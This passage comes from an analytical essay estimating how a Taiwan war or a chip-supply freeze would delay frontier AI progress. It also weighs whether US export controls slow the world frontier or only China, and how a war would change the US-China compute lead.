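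The delay would also depend on whether the goal is to match existing capabilities or to advance the frontier. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) found that the compute needed for modest capabilities fell by a factor of up to 8,000 over the period it covers. At the frontier, algorithmic improvements shared across the industry contributed a factor of only 7.5, while training compute grew by a factor of nearly 5,000. Reducing the compute needed for existing capabilities seems to be much easier than advancing the frontier through better methods alone.

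A war would matter mostly for frontier AI, so 3× a year is a better starting point than 10× or 60×. It could still be too low, because the "Secret Sauce" analysis leaves out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering and account for a lot of recent progress.

### Do better algorithms need more compute?

Even a correct estimate of past progress might not apply during a chip shortage, because algorithms improved while compute was growing quickly. One study estimated that language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out where those gains came from. They trained small models with and without particular improvements from that period and compared how much compute each needed to reach the same accuracy.

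Most improvements did very little. Those that helped equally at every scale added up to less than a tenfold gain. The big exception was the switch from LSTMs, an older design that reads text one word at a time, to Transformers, the design behind modern language models. The Transformer's advantage grew with scale, from 7.9 times the LSTM's efficiency at an easy accuracy target to 29 times at a harder one that needed more compute. This switch and a later correction to the balance between model size and training data account for 88% of the gains that Gundlach's team could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale.

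Some apparent algorithmic progress comes from bigger training runs. A Transformer's advantage over an LSTM grows with scale, even if nobody invents anything new. During a freeze, companies would keep the advantage their methods already give them but wouldn't get the extra gain from more scale.

The 88% figure is uncertain because it extends the trends far beyond the models tested. The largest had about 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and frontier models are thousands of times larger.

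Cunningham and colleagues use a deliberately extreme formula to show what could go wrong. If A is the quality of algorithms and T is training compute, then:

capability = min(A, T) × T

Suppose A and T both start at 10, which gives a capability of 100. If researchers double A while T stays at 10, capability is still 100, so better algorithms would not raise capability until the chips arrived. If T doubles as well, capability rises to 400.

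They also give a good reason to doubt that the real world is this bad. AI companies may have developed methods that work best at large scale because they expected to have more compute every year. If they knew no more was coming, their researchers would look for ways to get more from small training runs, as university laboratories already do. This seems likely, though a large company might take a year or more to change direction.

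Researchers also need compute to test ideas. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure whether extra staff could replace missing research compute. They used data from 2014 to 2024 on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek to see how each company's mix of compute and staff changed as compute became cheaper relative to wages. From this they estimated an elasticity of substitution, which is 0 if companies need compute and staff in fixed proportions and above 1 if they can fairly easily use more of one to make up for less of the other.

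Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity of substitution between research compute and labor. They got 2.58 when they counted compute directly, and about 0 when they counted the number of near-frontier experiments it could support. They don't know which version is right. They had only 27 observations, and they assumed that research compute was always a third of training compute.

The disagreement matters a lot for whether AI could improve itself explosively, but less for a chip freeze. The number of near-frontier experiments a company can run is its research compute divided by the compute in a frontier training run. If neither grows, a company that could run ten such experiments before a war could still run ten a year later. Whichever side is right, research would continue during a freeze, but new ideas would get harder to find, and the company would have no extra compute to help find them.

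### A two-year freeze

Suppose training compute normally grows by a factor c each year and algorithmic efficiency by a factor a. If compute stops growing for T years and a share s of the usual algorithmic progress continues, the delay is:

T × (1 − s × ln a / (ln c + ln a))

With compute growing fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, algorithms provide about 40% of normal progress, measured in logarithms so that the two growth factors can be added. If algorithms keep improving at full speed, a two-year freeze in compute delays progress by about 1.2 years. If algorithmic progress also falls by half, the delay is about 1.6 years.

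| Normal algorithmic progress, per year | Delay if it continues in full | Delay if it halves |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 1.6 years | 1.8 years |
| 3 times | 1.2 years | 1.6 years |
| 10 times | 0.8 years | 1.4 years |
| 60 times | 0.6 years | 1.3 years |

Halving the rate of algorithmic progress is a reasonable guess. Algorithms have improved steadily while companies rapidly increased their research staff and compute. If a fixed research effort raised efficiency by the same absolute amount each year instead of multiplying it, then starting from a rate of 3 times a year, efficiency would reach about 3.2 times its original level after two years, compared with 9 times on the old trend. On a log scale, that is slightly more than half the usual progress, and the delay is again about 1.6 years.

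The "Secret Sauce" figures imply a similar delay. If compute grew 5,000-fold while shared algorithmic progress contributed a factor of 7.5, then algorithms provided about a fifth of the total gain on a log scale. A two-year freeze in compute growth would therefore delay progress by about 1.6 years, even if algorithms kept improving at full speed.

The delay would be shorter if growth in training compute were going to slow anyway. Training compute can't grow 5x a year forever when the world's stock of AI chips grows only 2.5x a year. If training compute also grew 2.5x a year, a two-year freeze would delay progress by 0.9 years if algorithmic progress continued at its full pace during the freeze, or by about 1.5 years if it continued at half that pace.

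Whitfill and colleagues are more pessimistic about algorithmic progress. In their main model, experiments are the only input to algorithmic progress, so halving the growth of compute eventually halves the growth of time horizons. When they add human researchers to the model, growth falls by about 45% instead of 50%. By the same arithmetic, a complete freeze in compute would eventually slow the growth of time horizons to about a tenth of its usual pace, and a two-year freeze could delay progress by up to 1.8 years.

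They also show why a lasting slowdown is worse than a temporary freeze. A freeze moves every later milestone back by roughly the same amount, but slower growth delays distant milestones more and more. Using OpenAI's own spending plans, in which compute growth slows after about 2028, they project that AI will complete month-long tasks with 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. This forecast assumes that no factories are lost.

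### Using the existing chips for training

Frontier developers could at first avoid much of the delay by moving chips from experiments to final training runs. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that these runs used only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024.

If a company in that position raised the share of its compute used for final training runs from 10% to 50%, it could use five times as much compute for them without buying more chips. That increase equals a normal year's growth in training compute and provides about seven months of overall progress. The delay from a two-year freeze would fall from 1.6 years to about 1.0.

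But the company could do this only once, and it would have 44% less compute for experiments. If that loss slowed algorithmic progress to a quarter of its normal rate instead of half, the delay would be about 1.2 years. Taking compute from customers would help less, since the 20% gain in research compute that OpenAI might get by limiting free use is worth less than a month of normal progress.

A government could do more for one developer by giving it chips from its rivals. The LessWrong post *Does the Taiwan invasion prevent mankind from obtaining the aligned ASI?* simulates this using figures from *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI systems begin doing AI research. In the simulation, the leading American developer normally multiplies its compute by 3.4 each year. After an invasion, new chips reach the United States 12 to 18 times more slowly, and the government may then merge the country's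 AI projects, which multiplies the leader's compute by 2.5.

In one version of the simulation, progress is proportional to compute and the invasion comes 18 months after the May 2025 start. Without a merger, the leader takes 33 months to reach the simulation's target of 10²⁹ operations, compared with about 28 months if there is no war. With a merger, it takes only about 25 months, which is faster than with no war.

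That result overstates the benefit of mergers, because engineers would have to move their work to unfamiliar data centres and the rival companies' research would stop. The 2.5-fold gain also equals only nine months of the simulation's assumed growth, so the leader would fall behind its old path if the shortage lasted several years. Still, the result shows that the most advanced project might hardly slow down during the first year of a war, even while the industry as a whole was in serious trouble.

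### From a freeze to a war

If a two-year freeze delays progress by 1.6 years, then at the same rate the eight-month gap in new chips after a four-month power cut would delay progress by about six months. Developers could avoid most of that delay by moving chips from other uses into training, so a short blockade might delay the next frontier model by only a few weeks.

An invasion that destroyed the fabs would cause a much longer delay. Suppose the world got almost no new AI chips for two years, and compute then grew at half its usual rate for three more while other countries built replacement fabs. If algorithmic progress slowed to the same extent, AI would fall 1.6 years behind schedule in the first two years and another 1.5 in the next three. Shifting chips into training might recover about half a year, leaving a delay of about two and a half years.

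Output from the surviving plants hardly changes the delay at first. If a tenth of production continued for two years, the extra compute would add about two weeks of normal progress. If half continued, it would add about two months. Faster algorithmic progress could make a bigger difference. If algorithms normally improved tenfold a year and that pace didn't slow, the five-year disruption would delay progress by less than a year and a half, even if companies didn't move any chips.

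These estimates leave out bankruptcies, cyberattacks and the destruction of data centres. Any of these could reduce existing compute or break up research teams, which would delay progress more than a lack of new chips would.

### What forecasters have said

Few people have published an estimate of the delay to AI itself. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* states confidently that a war would slow AI by disrupting access to compute. However, its figures cover only chip production, and it calls for proper modeling of the effect on AI.

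*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) is the best-known forecast to include such a war, though it is now mainly of historical interest. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders multiplied the probabilities of ten necessary steps to estimate a 0.4% chance that AI would be able to do nearly all valuable work, at human cost or less, by 2043. They gave a 70% probability to one of these steps, that no war would derail progress. This step covered any war, but their main example was a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, and they argued that sanctions alone would shut down most of the world's AI chip production.

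Readers objected that Samsung seemed only about one generation behind TSMC and Intel about two, and that Nvidia had recently used Samsung to make graphics chips. The reply was that losing TSMC would still delay such AI by a few years, because moving designs to Samsung and building new fabs would take time. That delay could easily push its arrival past 2043 if it was otherwise likely to arrive shortly before then.

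A delay of a few years still looks about right for an invasion, even though the forecast as a whole was very pessimistic about AI. Part of its reasoning is outdated, because in 2023 Nvidia seemed unlikely to outbid Apple for Samsung's capacity, and it can now outbid almost anyone. But this might not help much, because Nvidia would have nowhere to move its production if AI chips already filled Samsung's best fabs when the war began.

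In December 2025, traders on a small play-money prediction market, *Would a China-Taiwan war shorten AI timelines?*, gave an 18% chance that military research spending would outweigh the damage to the chip supply. The market is weak evidence because it would pay out according to how a Metaculus forecast for the arrival of general AI changed, and that forecast could move earlier during a war because of an unrelated breakthrough. But 18% seems sensible. Military money could buy more researchers and a larger share of the existing chips, but it couldn't produce many new chips in the first two years.

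### If AI does the research

A chip shortage would delay AI progress more once AI systems did much of the AI research. AI researchers are copies of a model running on chips, so the number a company can run depends on its compute, while its number of human researchers does not. Tadepalli compares better efficiency to population growth, because it lets the same chips run more AI researchers.

A hypothetical company has 1,000 human researchers and enough chips to run AI systems that do the work of 9,000 more. If its compute grew 2.5-fold in a year, it would have the equivalent of 23,500 researchers. With no new chips and no gain in efficiency, it would still have the equivalent of 10,000, less than half as many. A company that relied only on 1,000 human researchers would have 1,000 in both cases.

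AI systems can't yet replace researchers this simply. Cunningham and colleagues describe a METR experiment in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Extra spending on human researchers kept producing results for longer. Still, companies are relying more on AI for research. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

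AI research might eventually speed up enough to sustain itself without new chips. Better AI would find better algorithms, which would let the same chips do more research, creating a feedback loop. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that for this loop to sustain itself, each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%. Anthropic's staff reported that AI had made them four times as productive, after a gain of 16 points since early 2025. That is about 9% a point, and the staff were probably overestimating. So the loop doesn't seem to be self-sustaining yet, but it is getting stronger.

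Tadepalli uses a different model and reaches a less certain answer. For the loop to sustain itself, AI must take over new research tasks quickly enough, and efficiency must improve quickly enough to supply more AI researchers. He measures each as a return that must exceed 1. His central estimates are 3.45 for new tasks and 1.07 for efficiency, and both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of his simulations. He warns against reading this as a 49% chance that the loop will sustain itself, because he chose the ranges to cover widely differing estimates.

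If the loop had become self-sustaining before a war, the loss of new chips might hardly delay AI. In Tadepalli's equations, a developer with half as much compute takes at most twice as long to reach a given level of technology. If reaching that level would have taken six months with full compute, the delay would be at most six months.

### A shock in 2027 or in 2032

A loss of Taiwan's chips in 2027 would come while compute was still growing quickly and packaging plants elsewhere were mostly unfinished. People would probably still be directing most AI research. The estimates above, which give a delay of about two and a half years after an invasion, fit this case best.

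By 2032, the United States should have several more TSMC fabs and its own advanced packaging, so the shortage would be less severe. Growth in AI investment may also have slowed. If training compute were growing only 1.5x a year by then, a two-year freeze in compute would delay AI progress by about half a year if algorithms kept improving at their full rate, or by 1.3 years if they improved at half that rate.

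But AI might be doing most AI research by 2032. Suppose this had raised normal algorithmic progress from 3x to 10x a year, and a chip freeze halved the pace. The two-year freeze would then delay AI progress by about 1.2 years, slightly less than before. Much more progress would be lost, though, because AI would have been advancing so quickly. After two years, effective compute would be 1/22 of its expected level, compared with about 1/7 if people were still doing most of the research.

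A war would delay AI progress most if it began when AI research depended heavily on new chips but could not yet accelerate without them. It would be hard to know when that period had ended. Tadepalli's model leaves out the compute needed for training runs and experiments, and a shortage of compute for either could stop a feedback loop that is self-sustaining in the model.

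## Do export controls slow the frontier or only China?

American export controls have probably put China a few months further behind the United States, but they have hardly slowed the world frontier. They mostly redirect chips from Chinese companies to other customers, most of them American, whereas a war over Taiwan would destroy the supply.

### How the controls work

The controls cover AI chips, their high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and the tools for making both. American law applies to chips made in Taiwan because their production relies on American software and machines.

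For chips, the main test is a score called total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits in each number

An H100 does about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP score is about 15,800. Since October 2023, the main export-control threshold has been 4,800. Nvidia designed the H20, a weaker chip for China, which scores about 2,400. TPP doesn't count memory, though. The H20 was still good at running trained models because its memory was faster than the H100's.

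The limits on memory and chipmaking tools are meant to stop China from making its own substitutes. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that the whole policy is aimed at advanced AI rather than semiconductors themselves, because developers need huge amounts of compute to build such systems.

The table combines the history in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) with the terms in Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) and National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

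| Date | Main change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Washington restricts advanced AI chips and the tools for making them |
| October 2023 | Tighter thresholds catch chips that Nvidia had redesigned for China |
| December 2024 | Controls extend to HBM |
| April 2025 | The H20 needs a licence; Washington relents in July, but Beijing then restricts H20 imports |
| January 2026 | Washington considers sales of the H200 and similar chips case by case |
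| November 2026 | Controls extend to Chinese companies' use of chips in foreign data centres |

The H200 is an H100 with more memory. It was the most powerful AI chip that Washington had ever approved for China, according to McGuire in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, though Nvidia's newest chips are two generations ahead of it. Sales to China can't exceed half the number sold to American customers, and they can't reduce the production capacity available to those customers. The chips also have to go through testing in the United States, where the government collects a 25% tariff.

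Beijing then kept most of the H200s out. The first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, came only in August. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland. By November about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong. Nvidia stopped shipping them that month without explaining why.

The November rule closes a large gap. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that earlier official guidance had left renting computing power outside the export rules. Chinese companies could therefore use chips in Malaysia that they couldn't import. Suppliers now need a licence if a data centre anywhere will give a Chinese company access to more than 12 million TPP, the equivalent of about 750 H100s. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access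 to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) says the rule exempts systems that recommend products or posts, and gives data centres that already serve such customers 90 days to get a licence. Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need licences too, except for American companies that report on their chips.

Taiwan has been slower to act. In June 2026 its government was considering matching the American curbs on AI chip sales to China, according to The Business Times' *Taiwan eyes curbs on AI chip sales to China* (2026). Unauthorised exports of AI chips to China were not then a crime in Taiwan, and its leaders were uncomfortable about restricting their most important industry. A Taiwanese law could matter a lot for enforcement because Taiwanese companies assemble so many AI servers.

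### How much compute China has

The American share of the AI compute sold since 2022 is about 72%, compared with 10% for China. Export controls are only part of the reason, since American companies also have far more money to spend. China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, can't yet fill the gap. Epoch AI expects it to make 1.5 million chips in 2026, against 5.9 million for Nvidia. Huawei's chips are also much weaker, so its output comes to about 880,000 H100-equivalents, under 4% of Nvidia's 23 million. The real difference is probably larger, because Huawei's software is less mature and gets less out of each chip. DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, couldn't complete a training run on Huawei's chips even with help from Huawei's engineers.

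Even this output relies on foreign parts. Chinese firms stockpiled more than 10 million HBM stacks before the December 2024 controls, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. Of Huawei's 1.5 million chips, only about 240,000 will use Chinese-made HBM, and half will use slower memory. TSMC also unknowingly made an estimated 2 million or more processor dies for Huawei, which ordered them through shell companies. The November rule also tightens the checks that chipmakers must carry out on such orders.

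If Huawei had only Chinese HBM, its disadvantage would be the product of two ratios:

Nvidia's output ÷ Huawei's output = ratio of usable HBM × ratio of compute per gigabyte of HBM

In 2026 this is 73 × 2.7, or nearly 200. By 2028 the first factor falls to 11, because Chinese memory production should have grown a lot. The second rises to 9, because Nvidia's chips will have improved faster than Huawei's, and the product is about 100. The controls on memory are therefore the tighter limit for now. The controls on tools become the tighter limit later, because Huawei's manufacturing partner SMIC can't match TSMC's newest processes without ASML's EUV machines. Even in an optimistic case, with 18 times as much Chinese HBM capacity, Epoch AI expects Huawei's 2030 output to be 12% to 18% of what Nvidia will make in 2028.

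Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents (90% range 290,000 to 1.6 million) into China through 2025, about a third of the country's total compute.

The estimate comes from two separate methods. One adds up the chips in indictments and press investigations, then adjusts for false allegations and undetected smuggling, which gives about 530,000. The other multiplies the number of black-market sellers in China by the number of chips each probably sells, which gives about 700,000. The rough agreement is reassuring, but neither method is precise. Two alleged schemes, involving employees of the server maker Supermicro and the cloud company Megaspeed, make up nearly 90% of the computing power in the first method's list of cases, and most of the allegations have not been proven in court. Epoch AI also thinks the share of smuggling that authorities catch could be anywhere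 from 10% to 80%.

Trade records offer some independent support. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

These figures exclude chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, which could be a very large omission. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the November rules might cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). At about $40,000 per current Nvidia chip, a quarter of the lower figure would buy roughly as much compute as Huawei will make in 2026. If the rules work, they could hurt Chinese developers more than the original chip ban did.

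Beijing's own policy also matters. The 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong equal about two-thirds of Huawei's output for the year, so China has been turning away a lot of the compute that Washington was willing to sell it.

### Why the model gap is only months

China is much closer to the United States in models than in chips. At the start of 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a gap of four to 14 months.

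This is about what the growth rates used earlier for a chip freeze would predict. If American developers have R times as much compute as Chinese ones, and c and a are again the yearly growth factors for compute and algorithms, the lag in years should be roughly:

ln R / (ln c + ln a)

With R at 7, c at 5 and a at 3, the lag is about nine months. The formula assumes that both countries have equally good methods and concentrate their compute to the same degree. Neither assumption is quite right, and Chinese developers also get some advantages from being behind. They can read American research and see which approaches worked. OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of training on its models' answers, which would be a cheap way to copy some of their abilities. So the close match between nine months and seven is partly luck, but the calculation explains why a sevenfold gap in compute doesn't produce a gap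 of several years.

### Where the other chips go

AI chipmakers sell everything they can make, so a lost Chinese order doesn't leave a factory idle. The world's compute has kept growing quickly with the controls in force.

Selling older chips to China may reduce the world's supply of compute. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, argues that every H200 sold to China deprives the United States of more computing power than China gains. An H200 uses much of the same scarce memory, wafer and packaging capacity as a newer chip, but provides less compute per unit of that capacity. Nvidia's average chip in 2026 provides about 3.9 H100-equivalents of compute, according to Epoch AI. If making one took as much of the scarce capacity as making two H200s, then producing 100,000 H200s for China would displace 50,000 newer chips. China would gain 100,000 H100-equivalents, while other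 buyers would lose 195,000. Nvidia reportedly chose in 2026 to move H200 capacity to its new Vera Rubin chips to meet American demand.

But the extra chips don't help the United States much. Suppose that without controls China would have 20% of the world's AI compute instead of 10%, and the United States 62% instead of 72%. By the formula for the lag, halving China's compute sets it back about three months. The same chips increase American compute by only 16%, which brings American progress forward by about three weeks.

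The 20% is a guess, and the effect could be much larger. IFP estimated that unrestricted H200 exports would shrink the American compute advantage to between 1.2 and 6.7 times, depending on how many H200s Chinese companies bought and how widely developers used 4-bit numbers, which newer chips handle much better. At 1.2 times, the lag would be less than a month, but that seems unlikely while Beijing is refusing most of the H200s on offer.

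### Ways the controls could slow everyone

Export controls are unlikely to leave Nvidia with much less to spend on designing its next chip. Its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors that the November rules wouldn't affect its total revenue because so many other customers were waiting. In the quarter to October, its H200 and related sales to China were $2.4 billion, about 2% of its data-centre revenue. Losing those sales would matter more if AI demand fell and Nvidia needed Chinese buyers. Toolmakers such as ASML are more exposed, since China has been one of their largest markets, but cuts to their research budgets would take years to affect AI developers.

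Chinese retaliation could do more damage, and faster. The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions* reported that China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures the day after the November rules came out. China's suspension of its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire later that month. A long cut-off of such materials, or of rare earths, is the most likely way for export controls to slow the frontier, because it could affect chip production outside China. But Beijing has reasons to hold back. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at Natixis, said in NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* that new rare-earth controls would wreck the trade truce, and that China badly needs to stop further American controls.

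Decoupling also leads China to build a second set of fabs and memory plants. This is wasteful, since SMIC's yields on a comparable process were reportedly below 50% in 2025, compared with 90% at TSMC. But China bears most of the waste. The new plants add to the world's chip output and take little from American developers apart from some tools and materials.

There isn't much sign that the controls are making American companies complacent by weakening their Chinese rivals. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceXAI are competing hard with each other and would have reason to hurry even if no Chinese company built frontier models.

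### Have the controls helped China's industry?

Critics of the controls, including Nvidia's Jensen Huang, have argued that keeping American chips out of China helps Huawei. Huawei's sales seem to support them. It expects AI chip revenue of $12 billion in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China’s AI chip crown in 2026* (2026). In the longer term, the controls could also improve Huawei's software, because developers who have to use its chips find bugs and help fix them, which makes the chips more attractive to other developers.

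IFP replies that Huawei can't meet the demand it already has, because of the controls on chipmaking tools. If a company is selling everything it can make, more customers raise its prices and profits but don't immediately raise its output. IFP also argues that Beijing would create a market for Chinese chips anyway, for example by keeping American ones out of important infrastructure.

The events of 2026 mostly support the second reply. Washington offered better chips than Huawei's, and Beijing still held back imports to protect Chinese suppliers. Beijing probably did this partly because years of controls had taught it not to rely on American chips, although China was already subsidising its chip industry before 2022. Lifting the controls now wouldn't persuade Beijing to rely on American chips again.

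The argument about efficient methods centres on DeepSeek. The company trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips. The H800 was a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips, which Nvidia made to comply with the 2022 rules. DeepSeek's engineers rewrote low-level code to keep data moving over the slow connections and limited how many servers each piece of text was sent to. The final training run took about 2.8 million chip-hours, or $5.6 million at $2 an hour. That sum excludes earlier experiments and wages, so developing the model cost more.

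Some of DeepSeek's methods were clearly a response to worse hardware. But DeepSeek trained V3 on the H800, an American chip that Chinese companies could buy legally until late 2023, so V3 is better evidence of a badly drawn rule than of China's ability to manage without American chips. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) examined 130 Chinese language models from 2017 to 2024 and found that over 90% were trained on Western hardware. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money.

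Efficiency gains are also of limited help to the country that is behind. To make up for having half as much compute, Chinese developers would need methods twice as efficient as the American ones and would have to keep them secret. DeepSeek published its methods, so American companies can use them too, on many more chips. Any efficiency gains that the controls forced on China may therefore have slightly sped up the frontier.

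### Does a bigger lead make room for caution?

If the best Chinese model is seven months behind, American developers could in principle pause for three months to test a dangerous system and still be ahead. The controls account for three or four of those seven months, based on the rough figures above. That extra time would be enough for some serious safety testing, but probably not for solving a hard alignment problem.

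However, several companies share the American lead. If OpenAI stopped development for three months, Anthropic and Google could overtake it, and the controls help those two companies get chips too. A lead over China makes it easier for all the American developers to slow down together, but gives each one little reason to slow down alone.

So far they have mostly used the extra compute to go faster, and training compute has continued to grow fivefold a year under the controls. Washington hasn't asked for anything different. When BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that runs the controls, announced the November rule, it spoke of protecting national security and promoting the use of American technology worldwide, and did not mention giving developers more time for safety. Trump has suggested that Nvidia could sell Blackwell chips to Chinese customers in a few years, once better ones are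 available, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. That policy would keep China behind without limiting how fast either country develops AI.

The lead could still be useful later if a new model frightened American companies or their government into wanting a pause. They would find it easier to agree to one if China were seven months behind rather than three. But a pause of more than seven months would probably need China's cooperation, and the controls make that harder to get. The November rules came out just before the two governments were due to hold their first official talks on AI safety.

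## Would a war widen or narrow the American lead?

If a war destroyed Taiwan's fabs, the United States would miss out on far more compute than China would, but two years later it would probably still have several times as much as China. China would do better under a settlement that gave it Taiwanese chips or the tools for making them. Over ten years, the effect on the American lead depends mostly on how quickly China can expand its own chip production, which is very hard to predict.

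### Two opposed views

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that losing Taiwan would hurt the West much more than China. Western countries have no other source of high-end AI chips, while China invests as much in its chip industry every year as the United States set aside in the entire 2022 CHIPS Act, about $50 billion. They think an invasion could reverse the West's advantage in chips and give China a decisive lead in AI.

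The United States depends on Taiwan for AI hardware. Nvidia's Vera Rubin system alone relies on 150 suppliers and other partners there, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. But although China is spending heavily on fabs, Huawei's expected chip output for 2026 is under 4% of Nvidia's.

*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* gives reasons a war might widen the American lead. China would lose its imports of foreign chips, both legal and smuggled. The United States would keep its larger stock of chips, TSMC's Arizona plants and whatever Intel could make. The post says Chinese fabs would probably keep running unless someone bombed them, but it leaves open which country would come out ahead and describes most of this as speculation.

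As a rough calculation, suppose the world had 50 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026, with 72% (about 36 million) in the United States and 10% (about 5 million) in China. Suppose a war then cut American supply to a tenth of its 2026 level, and China could add only chips it made itself, 1 million in the first year and 2 million in the second. Those production figures are fairly generous to China, since its stockpile of foreign memory was due to run out in 2026.

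| Millions of H100-equivalents | United States | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 36 | 5 | 7 |
| Two years later, no war, compute growing 2.5-fold a year | 225 | 31 | 7 |
| Two years later, fabs destroyed | 40 | 8 | 5 |

Hendrycks and colleagues are right that the United States would lose more than China. It would be left with 18% of the compute it would otherwise have had, compared with 26% for China. But it would still have five times as much compute as China, so the LessWrong post seems right that the United States would be ahead.

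The American lead might even grow when measured in time. Before the war, with compute growing 2.5-fold a year and algorithms improving threefold, China needs about a year to reach the current American level, according to the formula used earlier for export controls. (The earlier figure of nine months assumed that training compute grows fivefold a year.) If, two years into the war, Chinese compute is growing 1.5-fold a year and algorithms are improving at half their usual pace, China would need about 20 months, because slower progress means that even a smaller gap takes longer to close.

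Espionage could narrow the American lead a lot. Hendrycks and colleagues think it is implausible for American companies to protect their models from the most capable states without crippling their own work. A stolen model would give China the results of American training, though China would still have fewer chips than the United States to run it on.

### Who gains in each case

The table shows which country gains relative to the other, so a country can gain even while it loses compute.

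| What happens to Taiwan's fabs | First two years | Ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Destroyed | China narrows the gap a little, but the United States stays well ahead | China, if its output roughly doubles every year; otherwise the United States probably stays ahead |
| Idle under a blockade | Much the same while the blockade lasts | The United States, if exports resume and it stops all sales to China |
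| Captured intact | Much the same, except that China also gets any finished chips in Taiwan | China does slightly better than if the fabs are destroyed |
| Traded in a settlement | China | China, especially if it gets chipmaking tools |

Existing chip counts support the two-year column fairly well, except for the settlement, whose terms nobody can know. The ten-year column is mostly conjecture. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) predicted that the United States would keep its lead in large AI computing sites for at least another six years, but that prediction was based partly on US control of the AI chip supply, which a war would take away.

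In the first row, the outcome depends heavily on how fast Chinese output grows. Suppose American supply stays at a tenth of its 2026 level for two years, then rises steadily and returns to its full 2026 level in the seventh year. If Chinese output starts at 1 million H100-equivalents and doubles every year, China's stock of compute overtakes the American one in the seventh year. If Chinese output grows 1.5-fold a year instead, China has about 60% as much compute as the United States after ten years. Neither result accounts for chips wearing out, which would hurt the United States more because more of its stock would be old.

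Doubling every year for that long would be very difficult without EUV machines. But China would have a few advantages in a long shortage. It has nearly half of the world's top AI researchers, according to Powers-Riggs and Bresnick. Its companies have also had years of practice with limited hardware, while American developers would have to learn some of the same skills during the war. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) suggests that the restrictions may have increased the value of models that users can run and adapt on their own machines.

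China's economy would probably suffer more than America's, which could slow its chip industry. The confidential 2022 study for American chipmakers estimated that a chip cut-off would reduce economic output by 16% in China and 11% in the United States, according to Newsmax's *Bessent Warns of 'Economic Apocalypse' if Taiwan Lost* (2026). But Beijing would presumably protect its fabs from budget cuts before almost anything else.

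A wider war could change the result in China's favour. Tom's Hardware's *Semiconductor analyst theorizes that China wants to destroy TSMC* describes the theory that Beijing would rather destroy the company than capture it, and that an invasion could also shut down South Korean chipmakers. Without those chipmakers, the new American plants would have very little high-bandwidth memory, while China would still have its own small supply. This is only a theory, but it is probably the best reason to think Hendrycks and colleagues could be right about the first few years.

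### Could China run captured fabs?

China probably couldn't make many AI chips in captured fabs, even if the buildings and machines survived. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Threatening to Destroy TSMC Is Unnecessary and Counterproductive* points out that Washington could disable the fabs without force by banning American companies from supporting them. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA make machines that deposit very thin layers of material or find tiny defects, and fabs have no good substitutes for them. Without these companies, China would struggle to maintain the captured machines, let alone install newer ones.

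Spare parts wouldn't be enough, because the toolmakers also provide people and software. In ChinaTalk's 2022 interview *What Happens Without Taiwan's Chips?*, Eric Breckenfeld of the American chip industry's association explained that ASML's engineers work next to TSMC's fabs, and he doubted that ASML would send anyone to help an occupier. China would also need its own chip designs and its own software for adapting them to TSMC's processes.

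China would also need TSMC's staff. Breckenfeld argued that most of Taiwan's value to the chip industry comes from its workforce, which would take a generation to replace. His fellow guest, Hassan Khan, expected many Taiwanese engineers to be stuck on the island and foreigners working for TSMC's suppliers to leave and take their knowledge to fabs elsewhere.

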